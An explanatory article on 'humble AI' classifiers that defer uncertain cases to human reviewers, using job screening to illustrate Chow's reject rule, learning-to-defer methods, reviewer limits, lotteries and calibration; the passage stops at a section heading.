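# Humble AI: classifiers that defer to people when they are unsure, and the evidence from hiring

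## What humble AI means and what it claims

Humble AI refers to automated decision systems that signal when they are unsure of a case and treat that case differently. One option is deferral, in which the model leaves the decision to a person, called the reviewer. The idea applies to any classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as "repay" and "default", or "invite" and "reject". Hiring is a hard test of the idea because employers rarely find out that they have rejected the wrong person.

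Screening determines which job candidates go forward to a recruiter or an interview. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025). Employers now narrow the pool with questionnaires, chatbots, games, recorded video interviews and programs that score CVs against a job description.

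Suppose a woman spent nine years as a radio officer on cargo ships, then ran a repair shop, then stopped work for fourteen months to look after her father. She applies for a post as a logistics coordinator. The employer's model was trained on data from several thousand past candidates, nearly all of them from warehouses, freight firms and business courses. A program turns her CV into the model's inputs, called features: years in related jobs, level of education and length of any gap in employment. The model uses these to compute a score between 0 and 1, and hers is 0.41. The employer invites everyone who scores at or above a threshold of 0.60, and these people make up the shortlist. A recruiter reads only the shortlisted files, so the radio officer gets a standard email without anyone at the firm having read her application.

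Now suppose that a warehouse supervisor with a very ordinary career also scores 0.41. The model has seen hundreds of careers like his, and about four in ten of those people did well. Another thousand such records would barely move the number, because whatever separates the good supervisors from the poor ones is not on the CV. This is data uncertainty, the doubt that remains however much a model learns from the inputs it has. The radio officer's 0.41 is a different matter. The model has seen perhaps two seafarers, and a few dozen more might push her score to 0.80 or down to 0.15. Doubt that more training data would reduce is model uncertainty. The shortlist treats the two candidates alike, since all it takes from the model is one number and a cut-off. (One prototype on a hiring platform instead shows recruiters the set of ranks that a candidate could hold.)

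### The argument from misplaced distrust

Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz of the University at Albany, and John Richards and Kush Varshney of IBM Research make the fullest moral case for humble systems. They made it first in a preprint, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), *Humble Machines*, and then in a magazine article for computer scientists, Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues (2023), *Humble AI*. They note that much of the public does not want AI to make decisions about them, even where AI outperforms human decision makers. They think this is because people expect these systems to distrust them. To the person being assessed, a model that estimates whether they will repay a loan or do a job well is judging whether they deserve trust, and people who have been judged untrustworthy remember it. The preprint offers this as a theory, without a survey or experiment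 to test it.

The part of the argument that matters for screening rests on the two kinds of error a classifier can make, not on the psychology. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable candidate whom the model accepts, and a false negative is a suitable candidate whom it rejects. Raising the threshold for acceptance reduces false positives but increases false negatives. As the threshold rises, the model rejects more suitable candidates for each additional unsuitable one it screens out.

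An invented example shows how much a higher threshold can hurt suitable candidates. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them suitable, and the raw scores of each half form a bell curve of the same width, with the two peaks two standard deviations apart. A threshold midway between the peaks rejects 79 suitable candidates and lets 79 unsuitable ones through. Raising it by one standard deviation is best for an employer who considers a wasted interview about seven times as bad as a lost candidate. The model then lets through only 11 unsuitable candidates, 68 fewer than before, but rejects 250 suitable ones, 171 more than before.

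Knowles and colleagues call a system with this setting "distrustful", and they describe two further ways it can go wrong. The first is that an employer may underestimate how common suitable candidates are. The best threshold depends on this as well as on the costs, so the employer sets the threshold too high, which does more damage when it was already high. The second is what they call the amplification of weak signals. A strict threshold is in the tail of the score distribution, where, they argue, decisions come to depend on accidental correlations. They mention a hiring system that rated people more favourably in video interviews when they had a bookcase behind them.

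This last claim depends on a premise that their appendix does not state. In the example above, a higher score is always stronger evidence that the candidate is suitable, so a strict threshold requires better evidence. The tail becomes unreliable when the model has learned its shape from very few people, because it may have fitted a quirk of those few rather than a general pattern. It is plausible that hiring data is this sparse, but a high threshold alone does not show that it is.

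### Why nobody sees the errors

An employer sees outcomes only for the people it selects. It can identify false positives when they do badly in interviews or take the job and leave within months, but it doesn't see how the false negatives would have done. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and it means that no one can compute the 250 in the example from the employer's own files.

Managers who set a strict threshold because they think most candidates are weak are also unlikely to correct it, since a filter that rejects most candidates will seem to them to be working. Knowles and colleagues illustrate this circular reasoning with an example from welfare. Indiana automated its eligibility checks on the assumption that many claimants were cheating, and thousands of people who were entitled to benefits lost them for "failure to cooperate".

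A wrong rejection can then make the next one more likely. A candidate who has been out of work for more than six months may be classed as "long-term unemployed", and a CV filter that uses this category in effect treats other employers' decisions to pass her over as justified. Each rejection lengthens the gap that the next filter counts against her. Fabris and colleagues describe a similar loop inside a single firm. Screening models are often built to predict how long employees will stay, but only people who passed the earlier screening have any such record. More data on people like the radio officer would resolve the model's uncertainty, but the threshold prevents the firm from ever collecting it.

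### What the three principles ask of a developer

The remedy borrows from D'Cruz's earlier philosophical work on trust between people. Someone who practises what he calls humble trust doubts whether their own feelings of trust and distrust are warranted, is curious about who might respond well to being trusted, and has a "commitment to abjure and to avoid distrust of the trustworthy". Knowles and colleagues use each attitude to guide work on a different part of a machine-learning system: scepticism for the features, curiosity for the labels (the recorded outcomes from which the model learns), and commitment for the costs and thresholds.

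Scepticism means that the developer assumes the features leave out something relevant and looks for it. In one method that the preprint cites, the system gathers more features about a person until it is certain enough. Lenders in East Africa assess people without bank accounts from their use of mobile phones. The "Rooney Rule" in American football, which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a coaching job, also adds information, because an interview reveals things that no CV contains. For the radio officer, scepticism might mean a short scheduling exercise before any decision. It would also help the warehouse supervisor, because new kinds of input can reduce doubt that would remain even with more data of the same kind.

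A weak point of the method is that inviting people to supply more evidence does little good if nobody uses it. The authors' own example of credit reports shows this. Credit agencies let people attach a correction of up to 200 words to their file, but the person must check that every agency has added it, and as far as the authors know, no lender's software processes it. The people with the most to explain are also often the least able to follow the procedure.

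Curiosity means collecting the missing labels. An employer could put some of the rejected candidates back into the pool, see how they do at interview or in the job, and retrain the model on the results. The simplest version replaces the threshold with a band of scores within which the system decides at random. The preprint also cites a subtler scheme by Dennis Wei, in which the threshold starts low and rises as the system gathers outcomes for people it would otherwise have rejected. Either way, the employer has to accept some poor interviews to get the information. Random choice within a band, though, provides information only about people in that band. If the band runs from 0.50 to 0.70, the radio officer at 0.41 and everyone like her still fall outside it.

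Commitment means accepting a less efficient process in order to reject fewer people wrongly. Deferral is only one of the measures the authors propose for this. They also want review boards to weigh the harm before anyone builds the system, developers to give the two kinds of error more equal weight (which lowers the threshold), explanations that tell people how to appeal, and monitoring of who gets rejected once the system is in use. Deferral appears under its technical name, selective classification, in which the model leaves everyone in a band around the threshold unclassified and passes them to a person. *Humble Machines*, a conference poster by the same group (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2022), reduces the programme to three techniques, one for each principle, and deferral is the third.

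The invented pool of 1,000 shows why the distinction matters in practice. If the employer keeps the strict upper threshold, adds a lower one two standard deviations beneath it, and lets recruiters decide everyone in between, the model rejects only 11 suitable candidates and lets 11 unsuitable ones through. The preprint's appendix gives a similar illustration, in which a wide band keeps the false-positive rate of a very strict threshold but has a much lower false-negative rate. These figures count only the model's errors, however. In the example, 477 people fall in the band, so the model's coverage, the share of cases it decides itself, drops to 52%. If recruiters turn down half of the 239 suitable people in the band, the total number of wrong rejections is about 130. That is far fewer than the 250 under the strict threshold alone, but more than the 79 that would result from moving the single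 threshold back to the middle, which would take no recruiter time but lead to more wasted interviews.

### Two other uses of the name

The software company DataRobot was selling a feature called Humble AI before the preprint appeared. DataRobot's *The Feedback Loop* (2020) explains that customers write rules for a model in use, each linking a trigger to an action. The three triggers are a predicted value outside the expected range, a numeric input unlike the training data, and a category that the customer has listed as unexpected. The possible actions are to count the event without changing the prediction, replace the prediction with a preset value, or return an error instead.

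None of these actions sends the case to a person, although the company presents the feature as a way to involve people when needed. An error message may lead to a human decision if someone has built a process for that. The replacement value is more worrying in hiring. DataRobot suggests a "safe" value, the one that introduces the least risk, but the product doesn't address who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. For an employer who fears bad hires, the safe value is "reject", so a rule could correctly detect that the radio officer's career is unlike the training data and reject her for it.

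An MIT-led group uses the word "humble" for medical AI. Its framework, BODHI, pairs humility with curiosity. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper with no trial, bases the system's response on how complex the case is and how much is at stake. The system asks for more information as complexity rises, and it sends high-stakes decisions to human oversight even when the case looks simple, so it may defer without being unsure. The group also plans to include a measure of certainty called the Epistemic Virtue Score. According to MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, a system that was more confident than the evidence supported would flag the mismatch, then request particular tests or recommend a specialist. In March 2026 the team was still working to build the framework into systems for one Boston-area hospital group.

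Some test evidence comes from Arslan and colleagues (2026), who ran two small language models on 200 difficult written clinical cases in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*. With the framework, 97.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers included appropriate clarifying questions, compared with 7.8% without it; for GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from zero to 73.5%. Overall quality improved by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini. The group argues on its project page, *BODHI Framework*, that models should nearly always ask questions in such cases, and perhaps they should. But asking 97% of the time shows only that a model follows an instruction to ask. Deferral in hiring depends on a system distinguishing the cases it would get wrong from those it would get right, and these results do not show that the models can do this.

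### Four conditions for deferral to help

If the employer does adopt deferral, whether the radio officer is better off depends on four things, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

A humble classifier must be less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Knowles and colleagues require the system to report calibrated confidence, meaning that about 70% of the candidates it rates as 70% likely to be suitable turn out to be suitable. They also warn that modern neural networks are notoriously overconfident. A model may give an unusual candidate a score of 0.05 with no sign of doubt, which is too far from the threshold for the system to refer her to a person. To test a model, researchers can sort past cases by confidence and check whether the errors are concentrated at the low end. In hiring, this test is limited to candidates whom someone let through, because the outcomes for the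 others are unknown, a problem called selective labels.

Deferral helps only if the reviewer does better than the model on the deferred cases, not just on average, because a case that is hard for the model may be hard for everyone. If the CV doesn't show what separates a good supervisor from a poor one, a recruiter reading the same CV is guessing too. But if the model is unsure about a candidate who was a ship's radio officer, a recruiter who knows that job can help. To test whether reviewers do better, researchers need the model's and the reviewer's verdicts on the same cases, and a later outcome to compare them with. Medical screening can often supply that outcome through follow-up, but employers seldom can unless they let some candidates through regardless of the verdict.

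Deferring a case to a reviewer must not make the reviewer's judgement worse. One familiar danger is automation bias, a person's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and intensive-care staff followed confident but mistaken suggestions. Deferral removes the suggestion but tells the reviewer that the model was unsure, and a recruiter may count that against the candidate. Recorded data cannot reveal this effect, so measuring it requires an experiment in which comparable reviewers judge the same files and are randomly assigned to see the message or not.

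Finally, the reviewer must have enough time. An employer with 50 postings, 100 candidates for each and a coverage of 80% sends 1,000 files to its recruiters. At five minutes a file, reading them takes 83 hours. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out that human oversight is fallible under time pressure, and a recruiter with thirty seconds per file may rely on the same employment gap that made the model unsure. We can learn little about this from a laboratory experiment with twenty CVs and a quiet room, so the evidence has to come from employers' own records of how many deferred files each recruiter received, how long each file stayed open, and how many of those candidates got an interview.

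## When a model should hand a case to a person

When a model defers, a person has to read the file. A rule for deferral therefore has to weigh the work of a review against the harm from the mistakes the model would make without one. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who wrote about machines for recognising characters in 1957 and studied the trade-off between errors and unanswered cases in 1970. Engineers call it a reject rule because the machine declines to classify the case, not because it rejects a candidate.

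### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, every deferral carries a penalty of c, and the reviewer is always right. If the model's best guess has probability q of being correct, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − q, so the model should defer whenever 1 − q is more than c. With two classes, let p be the probability of the positive one. The model answers "positive" when p is above 1 − c, "negative" when p is below c, and defers in between. With a deferral penalty of 0.2, the model defers when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. With a penalty of 0.5, it never defers, because its best guess is wrong at most half the time.

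For hiring, the calculation has to allow for unequal costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rejecting a suitable candidate costs the employer 4, advancing an unsuitable one costs 1, and a review costs 0.5. Let p now be the probability that the candidate is suitable. Rejecting her costs 4p on average, advancing her costs 1 − p, and deferring costs 0.5. Deferring costs less than rejecting when 4p is more than 0.5, so when p is above 0.125. It costs less than advancing when 1 − p is more than 0.5, so when p is below 0.5. The model therefore rejects below 0.125, advances above 0.5, and defers in between.

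The radio officer, at 0.41, falls inside the band. Rejecting her would cost 1.64, advancing her 0.59 and reviewing her 0.50. (Her actual employer invites only candidates at 0.60 or above. That threshold makes sense only if a wasted interview costs one and a half times as much as a lost candidate.)

Without reviewers, the same costs would put a single threshold at 0.2, where 4p equals 1 − p. Most of the band therefore lies above that threshold, and most of the people in it would have gone through anyway. The model would have rejected only those between 0.125 and 0.2. Whether deferral mainly saves candidates from rejection or mainly saves the employer some interviews depends on the threshold it replaces.

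As reviews cost more, the band narrows from both ends. If a review costs r, the model defers between r/4 and 1 − r, and these limits meet when r reaches 0.8. Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the band. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a share a of suitable candidates and wrongly advances a share b of unsuitable ones, the expected cost of a review is r + 4ap + b(1 − p). Comparing this with the expected costs of rejecting or advancing the candidate without review gives a lower limit of (r + b)/(4 − 4a + b) and an upper limit of (1 − b − r)/(1 − b + 4a). The table assumes that a = b.

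| Cost of a review | Reviewer's error rate | Model defers when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.05 and 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.125 and 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.175 and 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.12 and 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.16 and 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 20% | never |

The upper limit falls fastest because files with a high p mostly belong to suitable candidates, and each suitable candidate the reviewer turns down carries a penalty of 4. If the reviewer errs one time in ten, the radio officer's p is above the upper limit, so the radio officer goes straight to an interview.

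Two papers generalize this rule. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the two limits with a separate review cost for each true class, so they can account for a reviewer's errors. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a deferral cost that varies by case, as it would if some files took longer to read.

All of this assumes that p is accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The rule can still make the right decision with inexact probabilities, as long as they put the case on the correct side of each limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a deferral cost of 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same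 decision. But a candidate whose true chance is 0.30 gets no review if an overconfident model estimates it at 0.05.

### Why the least certain case can be the wrong one to defer

The warehouse supervisor also has a score of 0.41, so Chow's rule sends his case to a recruiter too. But a recruiter who reads his CV can only guess, whereas the penalty of 0.5 was set for a review that settles the matter. The review therefore adds 0.5 and leaves the employer with the same decision, for a total penalty of 1.09 instead of 0.59. The rule treats the two candidates alike because it depends only on how uncertain the model is, not on whether a reviewer could resolve that uncertainty.

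Deferring the cases a model is least sure about can produce worse results than not deferring at all. Suppose a firm receives 100 files of type A and 100 of type B. On type A, the model is right 60% of the time and the reviewer 55%. On type B, the model is right 85% of the time and the reviewer 95%. A rule that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 80% sends all the A files to the reviewer and leaves all the B files with the model. This gives 55 + 85 = 140 correct decisions, fewer than the model (145) or the reviewer (150) would make alone. The best division gives A to the model and B to the reviewer, for 155 correct decisions.

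*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes the same point with skin cancer. A model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment may hand all such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient would be better off with the model's guess.

### Learning to defer

Madras and his co-authors called their solution learning to defer. The model goes first and either answers or passes, and if it passes, a decision-maker outside the developer's control decides. The decision-maker may have information that the model lacks, but may also be biased or inconsistent. Training then scores the pair and not the model alone. For each past case, let s be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers. The joint loss is

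(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (reviewer's loss),

added up over all the cases. Chow-style training has the same first term, but in the second it charges a fixed price for every pass. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, for instance because the reviewer is never wrong. Chow's rule is thus the special case in which it doesn't matter which files the reviewer gets.

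They describe a simple way to do this and a more flexible one. The simple way keeps an existing model and adjusts two thresholds on its score to minimize the joint loss. This would still treat the radio officer and the supervisor alike, because it uses only the score. The flexible way also uses the candidate's features to decide when to defer, so the system can learn which kinds of files reviewers judge well and which they judge badly. This also matters for fairness. If recruiters penalize candidates for taking time off to care for family, a model with less of that bias should send recruiters fewer such files, even when it is unsure.

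*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the method a firmer mathematical basis. It counts every error as 1, whether the model or the reviewer makes it, so the expected loss on a file is one minus the probability that whoever decides it is right. The optimal rule is therefore to defer when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. If each review also carries a penalty, the rule subtracts it from the reviewer's probability of being right. On type B files that probability is 0.10 higher than the model's, so a review is worth having only if its penalty is less than a tenth of an error.

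A computer can't easily train on this loss. It jumps between 0 and 1, whereas the usual methods need a smooth slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The model gets one extra output. Where it used to divide 100% between "suitable" and "unsuitable", it now divides it between "suitable", "unsuitable" and "defer", and it takes whichever option has the largest share. The loss on one past case is

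−log(share of the true class) − R × log(share of "defer"),

where R is 1 if the reviewer got that case right and 0 if not.

The first term is the ordinary training loss for a classifier, which applies to every case and is small when the true class has a large share. The second term is small when "defer" has a large share, but it applies only to cases that the reviewer got right. When the reviewer was wrong, only the first term applies, and raising the true class's share lowers the share for "defer" because the shares add up to 100%. When the reviewer was right, one term favors the true class and the other favors "defer". Over many similar cases, the balance between them depends on how often the model and the reviewer are each correct.

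Mozannar and Sontag show that, at that balance, each class gets a share proportional to its probability, and "defer" gets a share proportional to the reviewer's probability of being right. For type A files, these quantities are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55. Dividing by their sum, 1.55, gives shares of 39%, 26% and 35%, so the model answers. For type B files, they are 0.85, 0.15 and 0.95, which give shares of 44%, 8% and 49%, so the model defers. The surrogate therefore leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule, a property called consistency.

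A simpler method is to train the model, train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare the two. With unlimited data and models of any complexity, this produces the same rule as joint training. Mozannar and Sontag show how it fails when the model has to be simple. In their example, the data contain a large group and a small one, and the reviewer classifies the large group perfectly. A straight-line classifier trained on both groups fits neither. Joint training leaves the large group to the reviewer and uses the line for the small one, where it works. An optional weight in the loss strengthens this effect by giving less importance to cases that the reviewer already gets right.

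The drawback is that a model specialised in one reviewer's weak spots performs worse without that reviewer. The consistency result is also limited, because it concerns the best of all possible functions, while real models come from a restricted set. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) discuss a further test. If some model in the set could, together with its reviewers, make no errors, then minimising the surrogate should find a model that does equally well. Earlier work had shown that Mozannar and Sontag's loss fails this test, and Mao and colleagues construct losses that pass it.

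For an employer, the difficulty is getting the data, not choosing the loss function. Training requires the file, the reviewer's verdict and the correct answer for every past case. Because of selective labels, the correct answer is missing for rejected candidates, and a firm might use its recruiters' past decisions instead. But if the same recruiters then act as reviewers, they are right by definition, and the optimal rule is to defer every case until reviews cost too much.

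### Reviewers who are few, different or tired

We have assumed so far that the reviewer has time for every file the rule sends. If she doesn't, the simplest fix is to cap the share of deferred cases and minimise the cost of errors under that cap, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes. That still leaves open which files to send her within the cap.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the reviewer should get the cases where her advantage over the model is largest. Suppose the earlier example also has 100 files of type C, on which the model is right 70% of the time and the reviewer 90%. If she has time for only 100 files, she should get the C files, where she gains 20 points, rather than the B files, where she gains 10. The A files come last, even though the model is least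 confident about them. To account for her limited time, the proof deducts the same amount from her accuracy on every type of file. With a deduction of 15 points, she still beats the model on type C (75% against 70%) but no longer on type B (80% against 85%).

Their set-up fixes each side's share of the work rather than capping it. Some organisations would write the rule this way, for example by requiring a person to handle 10% of cases. But if recruiters must read 250 of these 300 files, they will have to take 50 of type A, where they do worse than the model. A firm that wants people involved for other reasons may accept this, but it shouldn't expect the extra human review to improve decisions.

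Deferring a fixed share of cases also fails to account for the queue. When files pile up, each new one has to wait and may delay those behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its optimal rule, which defers a case when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the review fee plus the future waiting that one more case would cause. The same candidate might therefore get a review when the queue is short and an automatic decision when it is long.

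Suppose each waiting file costs 0.01 per round and the recruiter finishes a file in half of the rounds. Under their formulas, if b files are already waiting and no more arrive, adding another raises the cost of clearing the queue by 0.01 × (b + 1)/0.5. With nine files waiting, the increase is 0.20, which raises the cost of a review from 0.5 to 0.7 and narrows the hiring example's deferral band to between 0.175 and 0.30. With fourteen waiting, a review costs 0.8 and the model stops deferring. If more files keep arriving, the added cost is at least as high.

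Saketos and colleagues also deal with a model whose reliability is unknown at the start. The system learns whether the model was right only when a reviewer has looked at the case. If a few lucky early results make the model seem accurate, the system stops deferring and gets no further evidence to correct that impression. This is the selective-labels problem again. Their algorithm guards against it by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews come in. This works because they assume that reviewers are always right, whereas in hiring a recruiter's verdict is an opinion that can itself be wrong.

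The rule extends easily to several reviewers. Each reviewer has an expected cost on each file, made up of the chance of an error and a fee, and the file goes to the reviewer or model with the lowest expected cost. The radio officer's file would go to a recruiter who once worked in shipping. Collecting the training data is harder. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that the standard methods need every reviewer's answer on every training case. For five recruiters and 2,000 old files, at five minutes a file, that means 833 hours of reading. Their method asks at most one reviewer about each case, which would cut the reading to 167 hours or less, but it assumes that the firm already knows the right answer for all 2,000 files.

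A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy women in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's optimal rule is Mozannar and Sontag's, but uses the reviewer's accuracy at the time. The model should defer when the reviewer is then at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. If the reviewer's accuracy on type B files drops from 95% to 80% by four o'clock, the model should keep those files from then on.

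A system can track such a change in two ways. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume its shape in advance. In one of their curves, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, then falls towards 70% as they read more files. The system counts those files, and its training keeps the reviewer's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. Mou and colleagues assume no shape and instead give the system a record of whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct. This record covers only deferred cases, a weakness they acknowledge, so a system that has nearly stopped deferring won't detect that the reviewer has recovered after a break. They also warn that an employer could use the record to monitor its staff.

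The available reviewers also change over time, and a firm may see the outcome of only the decision it made. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) handles both problems by having the system occasionally choose at random among the model's possible answers and the available reviewers, so that it keeps learning about each.

Zhang and Mou test their systems mostly on simulated reviewers, whose accuracy depends on the hour or the workload and not on the difficulty of the file. Even with real recruiters, neither approach would transfer easily to hiring, because evidence that a recruiter was right at a particular time arrives months later or never.

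### Filling a fixed number of places

Chow's rule and learning to defer both treat each case separately. An employer with twenty interview slots can't do that, because inviting one candidate means not inviting another. The threshold becomes the score of the twentieth-best candidate, so someone who scores 0.41 may get an interview in a weak pool but not in a strong one.

This changes which doubts are worth resolving. Suppose the twentieth candidate has a score of 0.45 and the radio officer, at 0.41, just misses out. After reading the file, a recruiter who knows the radio officer's old job would put her chances at either 0.80 or 0.15. These average 0.41 only if the higher figure comes up 40% of the time. When it does, the radio officer takes the last slot and the expected number of suitable candidates rises by 0.35; otherwise nothing changes. On average the review adds 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 suitable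 candidates. Replacing an unsuitable person with a suitable one avoids both a lost candidate (4) and a wasted interview (1), so the review saves an average of 5 × 0.14 = 0.70, more than the 0.5 it costs.

The warehouse supervisor is also at 0.41, and a review that leaves him there adds nothing. Reviewing someone at 0.90 who might really be at 0.75 or 0.99 doesn't help either, because she gets a slot regardless. However unsure the model is about a candidate, a review is useful only if it might move somebody across the line. Its value is the chance of that happening, multiplied by how much better the new choice is than the old.

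The reviewer's task also changes. Suppose fifteen candidates are clearly in and ten are competing for the last five slots. The recruiter has to compare those ten with one another, and each time she wrongly picks one, she also wrongly rejects a better one. Learning to defer rates a reviewer by the probability that she classifies a single file correctly, which doesn't capture this. Wu and colleagues' result comes closest, because there too one case can take a place from another, but their limit is on how many files a reviewer reads, not on how many candidates succeed.

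### Asking for more information

A human reviewer works from the same file the model used. The system could instead collect more information, for example by giving the radio officer the scheduling exercise. Bakker and colleagues take this approach, which is called active feature acquisition.

The decision to ask uses the same arithmetic as the decision to defer. For the employer without a fixed number of slots, the best option for her was a review, at an expected cost of 0.50. Suppose the exercise would show that her chances are either 0.80 or 0.15, again with probabilities of 40% and 60%. After a good result, the employer would advance her, at an expected cost of 0.20. After a bad one, it would send her to a reviewer, at 0.50, because rejecting her would cost 0.60. The average is 0.38, compared with 0.50 for a review without the exercise, so the exercise is worth setting if it costs less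 than 0.12.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a reviewer and a source of information together, before it has access to what the source contains. For a given reviewer, a source is worth buying exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee. The best source depends on the reviewer, since a reference from a ship's captain may be decisive for a recruiter who knows the trade but almost useless to one who doesn't.

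The choice of reviewer and the choice of source also can't be neatly separated in training. In an example adapted from Montreuil and colleagues, the first recruiter has an expected cost of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with an expensive test, while the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first recruiter without the test. But training with a natural-looking loss, which multiplies a term for the choice of reviewer by a term for the choice of source, favors the second recruiter, because the expensive test counts against the first even though nobody would use it.

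The fee in these formulas is the employer's, but an exercise mostly takes up the candidate's time. Unusual candidates would get most of the requests, and some would drop out, which loses the employer a suitable person just as a wrong rejection does. An evening's work is better than an automatic rejection for candidates below the threshold, but not for those the firm would have invited anyway. Paying candidates for the exercise, or setting it for everyone near the threshold, would spread the burden more fairly. Neither would help much if the model can't interpret the result because it has seen as few seafarers' exercises as seafarers' CVs.

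### Drawing lots

Sometimes no reasonable amount of further reading or testing will separate two candidates. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that a lottery is the fair response in many such cases. They build on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that lotteries can be fair. When there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, a lottery respects the claims of those who end up with nothing by giving them a chance, whereas a ranking gives no chance to anyone below the cutoff.

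Their second argument is that when many decision-makers keep choosing the same kinds of people, none of them learns how the candidates they rejected would have done. Some hiring algorithms address this with an exploration bonus, which raises the scores of little-known kinds of candidate. Making the same choices also has a large effect on the candidates. If ten employers use the same model and the same threshold, someone just below the threshold gets ten rejections. If each employer instead gave her an independent one-in-five chance of an interview, she would have an 89% chance of getting at least one.

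A lottery selects worse people on average because it ignores some of what the employer knows, but the loss is small when the candidates are nearly equal. If an employer tosses a coin for the last slot between a candidate with an estimated 0.45 probability of being suitable and one with 0.41, it will hire, on average, two fewer suitable people in every hundred tosses than if it always chose the stronger candidate. The loss grows quickly as the lottery includes a wider range of candidates, although the employer can limit it by giving stronger candidates better odds.

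An employer may also deny that anyone has a claim to an interview in the way a patient might have a claim to a scarce treatment. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from Broome, at least for private firms. A defender could make the weaker argument that candidates have a claim to be judged on their merits, and that a ranking which separates 0.45 from 0.41 because of noise doesn't satisfy that claim. The argument from learning doesn't depend on candidates having any claim, but it only gives the employer a reason to experiment, not the candidate a right to a chance.

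If the model can't reliably tell two candidates apart, "your score was lower" is no better a reason for a rejection than "you lost the draw", and it is more misleading. The complaint that rejected candidates deserve a better reason than losing a draw therefore applies to the score too.

Deciding who counts as a near-equal is harder. A lottery is a good way to decide on the supervisor once the employer has run out of affordable tests, because his 0.41 reflects something nobody can see in advance. A lottery for the radio officer would ignore a recruiter who could have told the employer whether she was closer to 0.80 or 0.15.

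## How a model's uncertainty is estimated and checked

Every deferral rule uses a number that employers cannot observe directly, such as the probability that a candidate is suitable. Developers can use several methods to estimate that probability, or to estimate how much to trust it, and each method measures a different kind of uncertainty.

### Calibration error and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose an employer knows whether each of 100 past candidates was suitable for the job. For each candidate, the model outputs a prediction, "suitable" or "unsuitable", and a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that prediction. The table sorts these invented candidates by confidence into five groups of 20, with the most confident predictions at the top.

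| Confidence | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Coverage if the model decides this group and all above | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 of 20 | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 16 of 20 | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| 80% | 14 of 20 | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 12 of 20 | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 11 of 20 | 55% | 100% | 29% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Here the gaps are 5, 10, 10, 10 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 8 points. The model is overconfident in every group. Any single row is weak evidence, though, because a model that is 90% accurate will still get 16 or fewer out of 20 predictions right about once in eight tries.

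The last two columns give the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against coverage, the share of cases that the model decides. Without deferral, the model is wrong on 29% of candidates. If it decides only the 40% of cases in which it is most confident, it is wrong on 15% of those. If the error rate falls steeply as coverage shrinks, the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence cases, which the model can defer to people.

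A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the developer relabels the five groups as 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 55%, the calibration error drops to zero, but the curve doesn't change because the candidates are still in the same order. A model that gives every candidate 71% confidence also has no calibration error, but its curve is flat at 29%, so using its confidence to choose which cases to defer is no better than choosing at random. Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them with fixed costs, while a firm that defers the fifth of its files with the lowest confidence only needs the files to be in the right order.

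### Recalibrating the score

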